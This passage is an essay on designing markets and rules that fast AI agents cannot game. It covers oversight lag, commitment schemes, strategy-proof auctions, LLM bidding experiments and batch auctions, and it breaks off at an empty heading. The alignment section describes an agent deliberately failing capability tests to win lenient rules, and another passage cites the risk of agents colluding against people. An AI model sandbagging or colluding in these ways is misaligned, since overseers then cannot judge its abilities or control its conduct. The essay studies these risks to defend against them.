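# Designing rules that fast AI agents cannot game

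## Why speed changes the problem of designing rules

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result, such as giving a scarce good to whoever values it most, and works back to rules that produce it even when every participant acts in its own interest. These rules, called a mechanism, turn the participants' messages or actions into an outcome and payments. Auctions and stock exchanges are mechanisms. Economists developed most of the theory with human participants in mind, but more and more participants are software agents, which are programs that pursue a goal on somebody's behalf with little supervision. These agents can act in milliseconds, while the people responsible for them, or for the market, need minutes or days.

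In a small auction, a seller offers one hour of computing time to three bidders, who value it at $90, $60 and $40. Each submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder gets the hour and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the hour is worth to them, the first bidder wins, pays $60 and comes out $30 ahead, and the other two pay nothing. The winner's own bid does not set the price, so no bidder can do better than to bid its true value, a property economists call strategy-proofness.

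Gaming a mechanism means profiting from it by acting within its rules in a way its designer did not intend. Breaking into the seller's computer to alter a bid would be a crime rather than gaming. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a case from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Employees asked for and got steep discounts, and the agent kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost without detecting that its customers were exploiting its prices. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The office employees were gaming the shop, because they were allowed to ask for discounts and the shop's way of setting prices made asking profitable.

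There people gamed an agent. When the agent does the gaming, its speed becomes part of the problem.

### Punishing cheats, or leaving them nothing to gain

A designer can discourage gaming by punishing it afterwards, as police do with speeding, or by choosing rules under which it earns nothing. In the auction above, for example, a bidder gains nothing by bidding falsely and may lose the hour.

The fine needed to deter cheating grows with the oversight lag, which is the time from an agent's action to the moment a human response to it takes effect. Suppose a trick earns *g* each time, the agent can repeat it *n* times a second, and the oversight lag is *L* seconds. The agent collects *g* × *n* × *L* before anyone stops it. If the authorities catch and fine a cheat with probability *p*, the fine has to be at least *g* × *n* × *L* / *p* before cheating stops being worth the risk.

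If a trick earns one cent and a person can do it once every ten seconds, that person makes 60 cents in ten minutes, and hardly anyone would bother. An agent that does it a thousand times a second makes $6,000 in the same ten minutes and $864,000 in a day. If the authorities catch half of all cheats, the fine for that day has to exceed $1.7 million to deter cheating, and somebody has to be able to collect it. That may work against a licensed trading firm with assets, but it will not work against an agent whose owner is unknown or penniless.

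If the rules bring *g* down to zero, the product is zero no matter how fast the agent is or how slow the overseers are. This is the main attraction of rules that make cheating unprofitable. Their main danger is that the same multiplication applies to mistakes. If the designer has overlooked a way to make a cent, a fast agent can use it many times before anyone repairs the rule.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that guardrails have to be in place beforehand, because autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant and human oversight in real time will often be impossible. The paper cites the precedent of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Drawing on earlier studies, it attributes the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed and largely recovered in well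 under an hour, to trading algorithms reacting to one another. A long oversight lag can do damage even when nobody is cheating, which is one reason exchanges use circuit breakers, automatic rules that pause trading when prices move too far.

People also have to notice a problem before they can respond to it, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will. In December 2025 the company ran a week-long market for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each of them about what they would sell and buy, and then an agent for each person posted offers, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. In the market whose results counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

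The company ran three more copies of the market for study. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale whose midpoint, 4, means even-handed. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

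This was a friendly market among volunteers at one company, with a version of Claude on both sides of every deal, and nobody was gaming anything. But people who do not know they have lost money do not complain, so if enforcement depends on complaints, the oversight lag never ends.

### What speed gives an agent

The most obvious advantage of speed is acting first. Suppose the seller of the computing hour drops the auction and offers the hour at a fixed price of $50 to whoever answers soonest. The bidders who value it at $90 and $60 would both take it. If the $60 bidder answers a millisecond sooner, it gets the hour, and $30 of value is lost. Both bidders have a reason to spend money on speed, although the extra speed produces no more computing time.

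Speed also lets an agent react to what others reveal. The second-price auction works as described only while the bids stay secret. If a seller's agent can read the bid of $90 just before the deadline, it can enter a bid of $89 under another name, and the winner pays $89 instead of $60. A human seller could try this too, but software can do it in the last instant of every auction it runs.

Tomašev and colleagues expect personal assistants to bargain with each other at ever higher frequency, which they call high-frequency negotiation by analogy with high-frequency trading. A difference of two or three dollars on an item, as in Anthropic's market, matters little to somebody who clears out a closet once a year. It would matter much more if agents made thousands of such deals in each person's name and the better agent won a little on most of them.

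An agent can also change itself, or its name, before the rules change. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals from a philanthropic funder, notes that people can copy, modify, simulate or delete AI agents, which complicates the usual approaches to identity and reputation. Banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another in a second, and a new rule against one trick achieves little if the agent has switched to a different one by the time the rule applies. Legislation is especially slow. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems will start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest, more than six and a half years later. They argue that the intermittent oversight existing institutions provide does not equip regulators to supervise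 agents or to intervene in what they do.

### Two meanings of commitment

The trick with the $89 bid fails if nobody can read a bid until it is too late to respond. A commitment scheme is a cryptographic way to arrange this by fixing a message now and revealing it later. The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a string of fixed length. Computing the string takes microseconds, but for a good hash function, nobody has found a practical way to recover the input from the string or to find two inputs that give the same string.

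In the auction, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The first bidder picks a long random number *r* and computes *c* = H(90, *r*), where H is the hash function.
2. It posts *c* in public before the deadline, and the other bidders do likewise with their own bids and random numbers.
3. After the deadline each bidder publishes its bid and its random number. Anyone can now compute the hash again and check that it matches what the bidder posted.

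Such a scheme has two properties, hiding and binding. It is hiding if *c* reveals nothing useful about the bid, which is why the random number is needed. Without it, a rival could hash every whole number from 1 to 100, see which result equals *c*, and learn the bid almost at once. With a 256-bit random number, the rival would have to search through 2 to the power of 256 possibilities for each bid. The scheme is binding if the bidder cannot change its bid after seeing the others. To pass its bid of 90 off as 61, the bidder would have to find a number *s* for which H(61, *s*) equals H(90, *r*), which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

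Binding depends on the assumption that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and hiding depends on the stronger assumption that the hash leaks nothing about its input.

"Commitment" has a second meaning, which is easily confused with the first because both use the word "binding". Suppose the first bidder reveals its bid of $90, wins, owes $60 and walks away. The hash proves that it made the bid but does not make it pay. To ensure payment, the seller needs a binding commitment, an arrangement that makes a party carry out a stated action even if it later prefers not to. The bidder might, for example, deposit $90 beforehand with a program that pays the seller automatically and returns the rest. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the founding document of a British research programme, lists "credible commitments" of this sort among the things that agents can do and people mostly cannot. "Credible"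 means that the other side has reason to believe the arrangement will hold. An agent might, for example, provably erase part of its memory or remove some of its own options.

### Agents that already trade

Agents with different owners already trade with each other and with shops, but in small amounts. *Compras con agentes de IA* (Enter.co, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that shoppers used agents to place about $20 million of orders through Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. The service was then three months old. Stripe had processed $40 billion of payments of all kinds in the same period a year earlier. *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (iProUP, 2026) reports that the consultancy Bain attributes 0.4% of online retail transactions worldwide to agents.

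Most of this trade still involves a person. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to a limited group of American subscribers in November 2026, asks the user to check and confirm every purchase, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), although OpenAI plans to let users set limits within which the agent can buy more freely. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) notes that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site. These precautions reduce losses by slowing agents down, limiting their spending or keeping them out. A spending cap limits the damage however long the oversight lag is, but only for one customer's account at a time.

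At an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, agents bought coffee and merchandise and paid one another for services without human approval. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) puts the day's total at just over $1,000. The host was promoting its own payment network, so the event is stronger evidence that the technology works than that there is demand for it. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a more cautious demonstration in which a traveller's agent bargains with a hotel's. The language models find each other and talk, but an ordinary program with fixed rules takes the buyer's terms and the hotel's sealed bid and works out whether a deal is possible. The traveller then approves the payment. That program is a mechanism in the economist's sense, and Cognizant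 built it because it did not trust language models to keep a price limit secret or to stick to one.

Public and private funders have started to pay for research on the problem. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £49.8 million into Scaling Trust, a programme to build tools that let agents deal securely with counterparties they have no reason to trust. ARIA argues that agents could make it much cheaper to find a partner, negotiate terms and enforce them. It also argues that work on secure coordination need not wait for AI developers to make agents more capable or better aligned with their users' wishes. ARIA acknowledges the risk that agents skilled in cryptography might use it to collude against people.

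In June 2026 ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a further funding call worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) justifies the call by noting that most safety evaluations test models in isolation. The call invites research on commitments that need no outside enforcer and limits on how fast agents may act, among other subjects. For its own programme, ARIA is also building an arena where agents will run small businesses that trade with one another, while rival teams earn rewards for finding ways to exploit them. ARIA expects to open it in early 2027.

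## Rules under which honesty is the best strategy

In the second-price auction for an hour of computing time, the bidders with values of $90, $60 and $40 had nothing to gain by bidding falsely. The same is true for any values and any number of bidders, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose a participant's true value is *v* and it reports *b*, while the others submit some combination of reports *o*. Write *u*(*b*, *o*) for what the participant ends up with, measured by its true value. A mechanism is strategy-proof if

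*u*(*v*, *o*) ≥ *u*(*b*, *o*)

for every participant, every true value *v*, every false report *b* and every combination *o*. Economists then call honesty a dominant strategy. The inequality has to hold for each combination *o* separately, so a participant needs no opinion about which combination is likely.

In the second-price auction, let *m* be the highest of the other bids. A bidder who bids more than *m* wins and gains *v* − *m*. A bidder who bids less than *m* gains nothing. That leaves three cases:

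- If *v* is greater than *m*, the honest bid wins and gains *v* − *m*. Any other bid above *m* gains exactly the same, because the winner's own bid does not set the price, and any bid below *m* gains zero.
- If *v* is less than *m*, the honest bid loses and gains zero. Any other bid below *m* also gains zero, and any bid above *m* wins at a price higher than the hour is worth.
- If *v* equals *m*, every bid gains zero.

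A bid of exactly *m* wins or loses depending on how the seller breaks ties, so it adds no new possibility. For the $90 bidder, *m* is $60. It gains $30 whether it bids $61, $90 or $500, and gains nothing if it bids less than $60. For the $60 bidder, *m* is $90. It could win only by bidding more than $90, and it would then pay $90 for something worth $60 to it.

### Why quicker reasoning earns nothing

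Suppose one bidder can read all the other bids and run any calculation it likes before it bids. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, this would be a large advantage. The $90 bidder would see that $60 was the bid to beat, bid $61 and gain $29, whereas a bidder who could not see the other bids would have to guess. In the second-price auction, the bidder's best bid is *v* whatever the others bid, so reading, predicting or simulating its rivals adds nothing to its gain.

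These rules remove one advantage of speed, because a person who submits their true value in the morning and never revises it does as well as an agent that reconsiders its bid every millisecond.

However, the proof assumes that each bidder knows what the hour is worth to it, so an agent that works this out faster or more accurately still has an advantage. If the value depends on something rivals know, such as a fault in the machine, their bids carry useful information and honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. The proof also covers only lies about value, not lies about arrival times, a dishonest auctioneer, fake bidders or bidders who learn to collude.

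Honesty can also stop being the best strategy when a strategy-proof auction is repeated. A seller who sees a bid of $90 today can set a minimum price of $85 tomorrow. The top bidder would then pay $85 instead of $60, so it has a reason to hide its value today. Agents that trade thousands of times a day will face this problem far more often than people do.

### Where no honest rule exists

Auctions are a favourable case, but voting can reward an agent for misreporting its preferences. Suppose five agents share a computer and vote on when to shut it down for maintenance, with ties going to the earlier slot. Two want the morning, two want noon, and the fifth prefers night, then noon, then morning. If everybody votes honestly, morning wins, which is the worst result for the fifth agent. If the fifth agent votes for noon instead, noon wins.

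In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on voting rules that always pick one winner from three or more options. If every option can win and participants may rank the options in any order, such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one participant's first choice always wins. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites the theorem as a reminder that strategy-proofness in a single-item auction is real but narrow.

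The theorem guarantees only that in some situation a voter can benefit from lying, and finding the right lie may take a lot of calculation. That difficulty has given some protection against manipulation by human voters, but it gives less against software that can try thousands of false rankings before each vote.

Payments offer one way out. Suppose three firms now decide on the maintenance slot and state what each one is worth to them:

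| | Morning | Noon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $70 | $0 | $0 |
| Firm B | $0 | $40 | $20 |
| Firm C | $0 | $10 | $40 |
| Total | $70 | $50 | $60 |

The rule picks the slot with the highest total, which is morning, and charges each firm for the loss its presence causes the others. Without Firm A, the other two would have chosen night and gained $60 between them. They get nothing from morning, so Firm A pays $60 and comes out $10 ahead. Firms B and C pay nothing, because morning would have won without either of them.

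If Firm B falsely claims that night is worth $31 to it, night wins with a total of $71. The other two firms now get $40 instead of the $70 they would have had without Firm B, so Firm B pays the $30 difference for a slot it values at $20.

Honesty is a firm's best strategy under this rule because its final gain equals its own true value plus the others' stated values, minus an amount that its report cannot change. The rule maximises the sum of all stated values, so a firm that reports honestly makes the rule maximise its own gain. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The second-price auction is a special case, in which the $90 bidder pays $60 because the $60 bidder would otherwise have had the hour.

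The other way to make honesty the best strategy is to restrict which preferences participants can have. Suppose the firms choose the number of maintenance hours each month, and each firm has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. If the favourites are 2, 5 and 9 and the rule picks the middle report, honest reports give 5. The firm that wants 9 still gets 5 if it reports 100, and if it reports less than 5 it moves the result further from 9.

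Assigning school places relies on a restriction of this kind, since each student cares only about their own place. In deferred acceptance, students apply to schools in order of preference. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. The Boston mechanism, which that city's public schools once used, differs only in that schools make every acceptance final immediately.

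This difference is why the Boston mechanism rewards lying. Suppose three schools have one place each. Ann and Ben both prefer school X to school Y, and Cara prefers Y. Ben has priority at X, and Ann has priority over Cara at Y. Under the Boston mechanism, X takes Ben and Y takes Cara in the first round, so Ann ends up at the third school. If she had falsely named Y as her first choice, she would have got in there. Under deferred acceptance, she can rank X first without risking her place at Y, because Y holds Cara only provisionally and gives her up when Ann applies.

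Even so, many people lie when honesty is their best strategy, and the rules don't protect those who fail to recognise that it is. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites a review of experiments in which only 30% to 70% of participants reported truthfully under deferred acceptance. In one experiment, the rate of truthful reporting was 65% to 70% under a variant that is not strategy-proof, compared with 45% to 55% under deferred acceptance itself.

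### Making the honest choice obvious

In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. A mechanism meets it if, at any point where a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

The sealed-bid auction fails this test. A bidder who values the item at $90 and bids that amount might lose and gain nothing. If it bids $80 instead, it might win against rivals who bid zero and gain $90, so the best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty. The bidder can see that honesty is still the better choice only by comparing the two bids against the same rivals, one case at a time, as in the proof.

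In a rising-clock auction, a bidder can see that honesty is its best strategy without thinking about the other bidders. The auctioneer starts the price at zero and raises it in small steps, and each bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. The honest strategy is to stay until the price reaches one's value. A bidder that values the item at $90 would get exactly zero by leaving at $50, and it cannot do worse than that by staying and being ready to leave at $90. If it stayed at $91, it could win only at a loss, while leaving would cost it nothing.

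If bidders are honest, the clock gives the same result as the sealed bids, because the $40 and $60 bidders drop out in turn and the $90 bidder pays $60. The clock takes more messages, since an auctioneer raising the price in steps of 50 cents needs about 120 rounds to reach $60. Software can easily handle that many rounds, though people would find them tedious.

Some strategy-proof rules have no obvious version. Deferred acceptance has one only for certain combinations of school priorities, such as when every school ranks the students in the same order.

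### Do language models bid honestly?

Li's standard was meant for people, who find case-by-case reasoning hard. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether it also helps language models. In their auctions, three copies of a model bid against each other, each with a value drawn at random between $0 and $49. They compared sealed bids with a clock auction that hid when rivals dropped out. They chose four older models because these still made mistakes. The table gives the average difference, in dollars, between bid and value.

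| Model | Sealed bid | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four bid too low on average, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too high. These averages understate the errors because bids that are too high cancel bids that are too low. Claude's typical sealed-bid error, ignoring direction, was about $2. Some sealed bids were $10 to $20 off, but errors of that size mostly disappeared in the clock auction.

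The models' written plans suggest a reason. The most common plan was to bid just below one's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids but is pointless in second-price auctions. GPT-4o wrote this plan in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price ones, so it seems to have used the same approach regardless of the payment rule.

It is less certain that obviousness explains the improvement. In an earlier experiment, which Zhu and colleagues cite, people bid better when they saw the price rise and when they saw rivals leave, but having to decide step by step had no significant effect of its own. The clock may help partly by showing bidders a price.

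Changing only the wording of the prompt also helped. When the researchers told the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, the average error in sealed bids fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Spelling out the two possible outcomes cut it to $1.29. Both effects fall just short of statistical significance after correction for the study's twenty prompts.

In a matching experiment with four students and four schools, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. A statement that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" cut this to 0.2%. (The paper also tried a step-by-step version of deferred acceptance, but it counted errors per answer rather than per pair, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

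Encouraging the models to think strategically made them perform worse. Asking them to consider what the other bidders would do raised the average auction error from $3.16 to $3.93. Asking them to consider what other students believed about them raised the ranking error from 4.2% to 9.1%. This reasoning can't help under a strategy-proof rule, and it gave the models reasons to abandon the right answer.

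A model's explanation is also a poor check on whether it understood the rule. The statement about winning and paying improved the bids, but the models repeated the point in none of the 600 plans they wrote after reading it. Another prompt made the models mention worst cases far more often but did not clearly improve their bids. An overseer would learn more about an agent's understanding by comparing bids with values than by reading the agent's reasons.

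### Newer models and smaller samples

An appendix reports repeat runs of the sealed-bid auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description, these models' average error was three cents. Many of their plans contained a formal argument for honest bidding, which the older models almost never produced.

But the researchers then described the same rule differently, telling each bidder that its "price to win" would be the highest bid by anyone else. This description is accurate, and honesty is still the best strategy. Claude Sonnet 5's bids had been exactly truthful, but with the new wording they were off by an average of $8.70. In 145 plans, it had worked out the correct bid for a first-price auction, which with three bidders is two-thirds of one's value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were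 unaffected. Because a capable model can reason correctly about the wrong auction, the designer has to test the wording of the rules as well as the rules themselves.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small models from Meta's Llama family in a second-price auction with three bidders, using values such as $40, $65 and $90. The winner bid its exact value in 30 of 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. The bidder with the highest value still won every time with both models. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from $75 to $100, and if the next-highest bid is $65, the winner pays $65 with any of them.

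Second-price auctions have the useful property that a wrong bid often does no harm. It costs the bidder money only if a rival's bid falls between the wrong bid and the bidder's true value. For example, a bidder with a value of $40 who faces two honest rivals, with values spread evenly between $0 and $50, gains about $8.53 on average by bidding honestly. Always bidding $5 too low reduces that gain by about 37 cents, or 4%. But this property also hides errors. Anyone who checked only whether the right bidder won would have seen no difference between the two Llama models.

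Thirty trials cannot show that a model is reliable. Even if the trials were independent, 30 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that bids a thousand times a second could make 95 wrong bids a second. The trials were also probably not very different from one another, since Llama 4 Scout bid exactly $90 in all of them.

Larger samples can mislead in the same way. About 40% of the sealed-bid plans that Zhu and colleagues collected were exact duplicates of others, because the models tended to produce the same plan when given the same value. Their main results hold without the duplicates, but thousands of plans contain much less information than thousands of human decisions would.

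Hoshino and colleagues tested more recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching markets with five applicants and five places. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, procedure, setting and set of preferences. The agents knew everybody's preferences, which makes it easiest to find lies that would benefit them. Under both deferred acceptance and the variant that is not strategy-proof, the agents told the truth substantially more often than people had in comparable experiments.

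Their honesty did not follow the theory closely, however. In top trading cycles, applicants exchange their priorities at different schools. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this procedure, but it did not always produce more truthful reports than the variant of deferred acceptance that can reward lying. If all applicants are honest, top trading cycles always produces a result in which no further exchange could help one applicant without harming another. In some of the job-market settings, most trials did not end that way, so at least one agent must have misreported in each of those trials. GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning switched off, and might do better with it on.

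Still, formal rules usually work better than free negotiation. A result is stable if no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. In the same study, deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, the result was stable in at most 60% of trials. When applicants could choose whom to talk to, negotiation did as well as deferred acceptance, but only for some sets of preferences.

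These experiments suggest that recent models usually find the honest strategy in simple auctions with familiar wording, but that a proof of strategy-proofness does not guarantee they will find it elsewhere. The experiments do not show how often agents err when they trade real money over long periods.

The proof still holds for bidders whose rivals make these mistakes. Honesty remains their best strategy even if those rivals are confused, malicious or a thousand times faster. But the mistakes undermine the designer's goal of giving the hour to whoever values it most, because that depends on accurate reports.

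### When the agent's abilities are unknown too

An auction designer doesn't know what the bidders want, but does know what they can do, which is submit a number. Someone who uses an AI agent may know neither its preferences nor its abilities, and needs it to act as well as report. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to this case. It treats an agent's preferences as whatever goal best describes its consistent behaviour, so the theory does not depend on whether software really wants anything.

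In the model, an agent's type has four parts: the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the world and the private information it will receive. The central assumption is that an agent can hide abilities but cannot fake them. For example, a program can fail a test of hard problems on purpose, but it can pass only if it is able to solve them. Each type can therefore pretend to be only those types whose tests it could pass.

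The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent reports a type, and can claim only abilities that it could demonstrate.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which states what to do for each piece of private information the agent might receive.
3. The agent receives its information and acts, with or without regard to the plan.
4. The mechanism pays a reward that depends on the report, the action and the state of the world. It can also forbid actions, which the model treats as an infinitely large penalty.

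The rules must make it best for the agent both to report honestly and to follow the plan. The designer has to check these together, because an agent might gain by combining the two kinds of cheating. For example, it could pretend to be weak to get lenient rules, then do something those rules were not written for.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. It states that a mechanism of the simple form above, in which the agent is honest and obedient, can achieve any result that a more elaborate mechanism can. To build the simple mechanism from an elaborate one, the designer asks for the agent's type, works out which message that type would have sent in the elaborate mechanism, and recommends what that type would then have done. If an agent could gain by lying about its type, it could also have gained in the elaborate mechanism by sending the other type's message,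 which contradicts the assumption that it was already doing its best there. This step relies on the assumption about abilities, since a stronger agent must be able to send every message that a weaker one could.

The principle is useful mainly for showing which results are impossible. If no mechanism in which agents are honest and obedient achieves a result, the designer can stop looking for a cleverer mechanism that does.

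A second theorem gives a test for whether rewards can produce a given behaviour. Suppose two types of agent have the same abilities, and the designer wants type P to do job 1 and type Q to do job 2. Type P values doing job 2 instead of job 1 at $3, and type Q values doing job 1 instead of job 2 at $4. P will do job 1 only if it pays at least $3 more than job 2, and Q will do job 2 only if it pays at least $4 more than job 1, so no payments can persuade both. In general, the designer considers each circle of types in which every type takes the next one's job, and adds up what they would gain before payments. If the total for any circle is positive, as it is here at $7, no rewards will work.

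Differences in ability can break such circles. Suppose a strong agent can do hard or easy jobs, a weak agent can do only easy jobs, and the strong agent prefers easy jobs by $5. A $6 bonus for hard jobs gives the strong agent a reason to reveal its ability, and the weak agent cannot claim the bonus because it cannot do the work. Only the strong agent can pretend to be the other, so there is no circle. The full theorem applies the same test both to the reports and to how the agent uses its private information after each report.

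This guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness in the second-price auction. Whether honesty is best depends on what the agent believes about the world and, if several agents take part, on what they believe about one another. The theorem shows that honest behaviour is one stable outcome, but the agents might settle on another if one exists. The designer must also be committed to the announced rewards. If a strong agent expects the designer to withdraw the $6 bonus once the agent has revealed what it can do, its best strategy is to fail the test.

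## Removing the advantage of acting first

In a sealed auction, a bidder gains nothing by bidding first, because the seller compares the bids only after the deadline. Most stock exchanges process each order the moment it arrives, and if two traders want the same shares at the same price, the earlier order gets them. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that this rule causes the race for speed in financial markets, and proposes that exchanges handle orders in batches instead, for example every tenth of a second.

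### The race to pick off stale prices

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 100 shares at $10.01 each and to buy 100 at $9.99. It earns the two-cent gap, called the spread, when ordinary investors buy from it and sell to it. Then public news raises the value of the share to $10.10. The firm's offer to sell is now stale, and whoever accepts it gains 9 cents a share, or $9. The firm rushes to cancel the offer while other fast traders rush to accept it, and the exchange carries out whichever message arrives first.

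Everybody has the same news, so speed alone decides who gets the $9. If ten equally fast firms take part, the one with the stale offer cancels in time once in ten races and loses $9 in the other nine, an average loss of $8.10. Each of its nine rivals gains 90 cents on average. The firm could have been one of those rivals, so it will keep posting offers only if the spread covers both its $8.10 loss and the 90 cents it gives up by not racing for other firms' offers. Ordinary investors pay the full $9 through a wider spread.

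Now suppose all ten firms buy equipment that is twice as fast. Each race ends sooner, but it still has one winner, and the prize is still $9, because the prize depends on how far the price jumped. No firm has gained on the others, yet a firm that had kept its old equipment would have lost every race. Budish and colleagues express this in an equation for *h*, half the spread:

*a* × *h* = *k* × E[max(*J* − *h*, 0)]

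Here *a* is the number of investors who arrive per second, *k* is the number of price jumps per second, *J* is the size of a jump, and E stands for the average. The left side is what investors pay and the right side is what the racers win. Neither side contains the firms' speed or what they spent on it.

Their data fit this. They compared a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, traded in New York, with the matching futures contract in Chicago. The two prices move together over minutes, but for a few milliseconds after one jumps, the other lags. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit per unit traded hardly changed. They estimated the profit from this one pair at about $75 million a year.

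Measuring the races directly is harder because ordinary trading records show only the winner. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message data, which also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their sample covers 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. For shares in the FTSE 100 index, they found about one race per share per minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume.

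Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick, a tick being the smallest step by which a price can move. Together, though, the races cost about half a basis point, or £5 on every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without races would make it 17% cheaper to trade at short notice, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The $5 billion figure extrapolates from one exchange in one autumn, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

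### How a batch auction works

A batch auction collects all orders that arrive in a fixed interval and treats them as simultaneous. On a stock exchange, it would run as follows:

1. For 100 milliseconds, the exchange accepts new orders, changes and cancellations without showing them to anybody.
2. It adds the unfilled orders from earlier batches and works out how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price.
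3. It finds the price at which the two amounts match, and every trade in the batch takes place at that price. If too few shares are left for everyone who bid exactly that price, the exchange divides them by lot or in proportion to the size of the orders. Arriving earlier within the batch does not help.
4. It publishes the price and the remaining orders, and the next batch begins.

If the news comes early in the interval, the firm has plenty of time to cancel its stale offer to sell 100 shares at $10.01. If it fails to, and three traders each try to buy the 100 shares, they have to outbid each other because speed no longer decides who gets them. Say they bid $10.09, $10.08 and $10.06. Any price between $10.08 and $10.09 leaves exactly one buyer. If the exchange takes the midpoint, the firm sells at $10.085, and competition between the buyers has cut its loss from $9 to $1.50.

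Traders can still gain from dishonest bids when orders are batched. The price depends on the bids closest to it, so a buyer who expects to be among them can gain by bidding a little less than the shares are worth to it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a remedy from the economist Preston McAfee. If necessary, the exchange leaves out the least valuable trade and uses the excluded pair's bids to set the prices for everyone else. Honest bidding is then a dominant strategy, and the market loses at most one trade, between a buyer and seller who would have gained little from it.

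The first step also assumes that the exchange keeps the orders secret during the interval, which encryption can help to ensure.

### A slower participant's chances

How much batching helps a slow participant depends on the length of the batch. Suppose two participants want the same item at the same price, and the slower one's order arrives a time *d* after the faster one's. The faster one's order is equally likely to arrive at any moment in a batch of length *L*.

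If the first order arrives in the last *d* of the batch, the second order misses the batch and loses. If it arrives earlier, which happens with probability (*L* − *d*)/*L*, both orders are in the same batch and a draw decides. For *d* up to *L*, the slower participant's chance of winning is therefore

(*L* − *d*) / (2*L*).

If *d* is greater than *L*, the chance is zero, as it is in continuous trading.

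| Slower by | Length of batch | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds | 25% |
| 1 millisecond | 100 milliseconds | 49.5% |
| 30 seconds | 100 milliseconds | 0% |
| 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 47.5% |

A batch lasting a tenth of a second makes two trading firms nearly equal, but it does nothing for a person who needs 30 seconds to react to what an agent has already seen. For that person to win 45% of the time, the batch has to last five minutes, ten times the delay. Everyone's orders then wait two and a half minutes on average.

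The formula also applies only when there is a single rival. Against 99 equally fast agents, the person in the ten-minute batch has a 95% chance of getting into the draw and then a 1% chance of winning it. Those agents may all belong to one owner, so a draw is fair only if nobody can enter it under several names.

### Just before the batch closes

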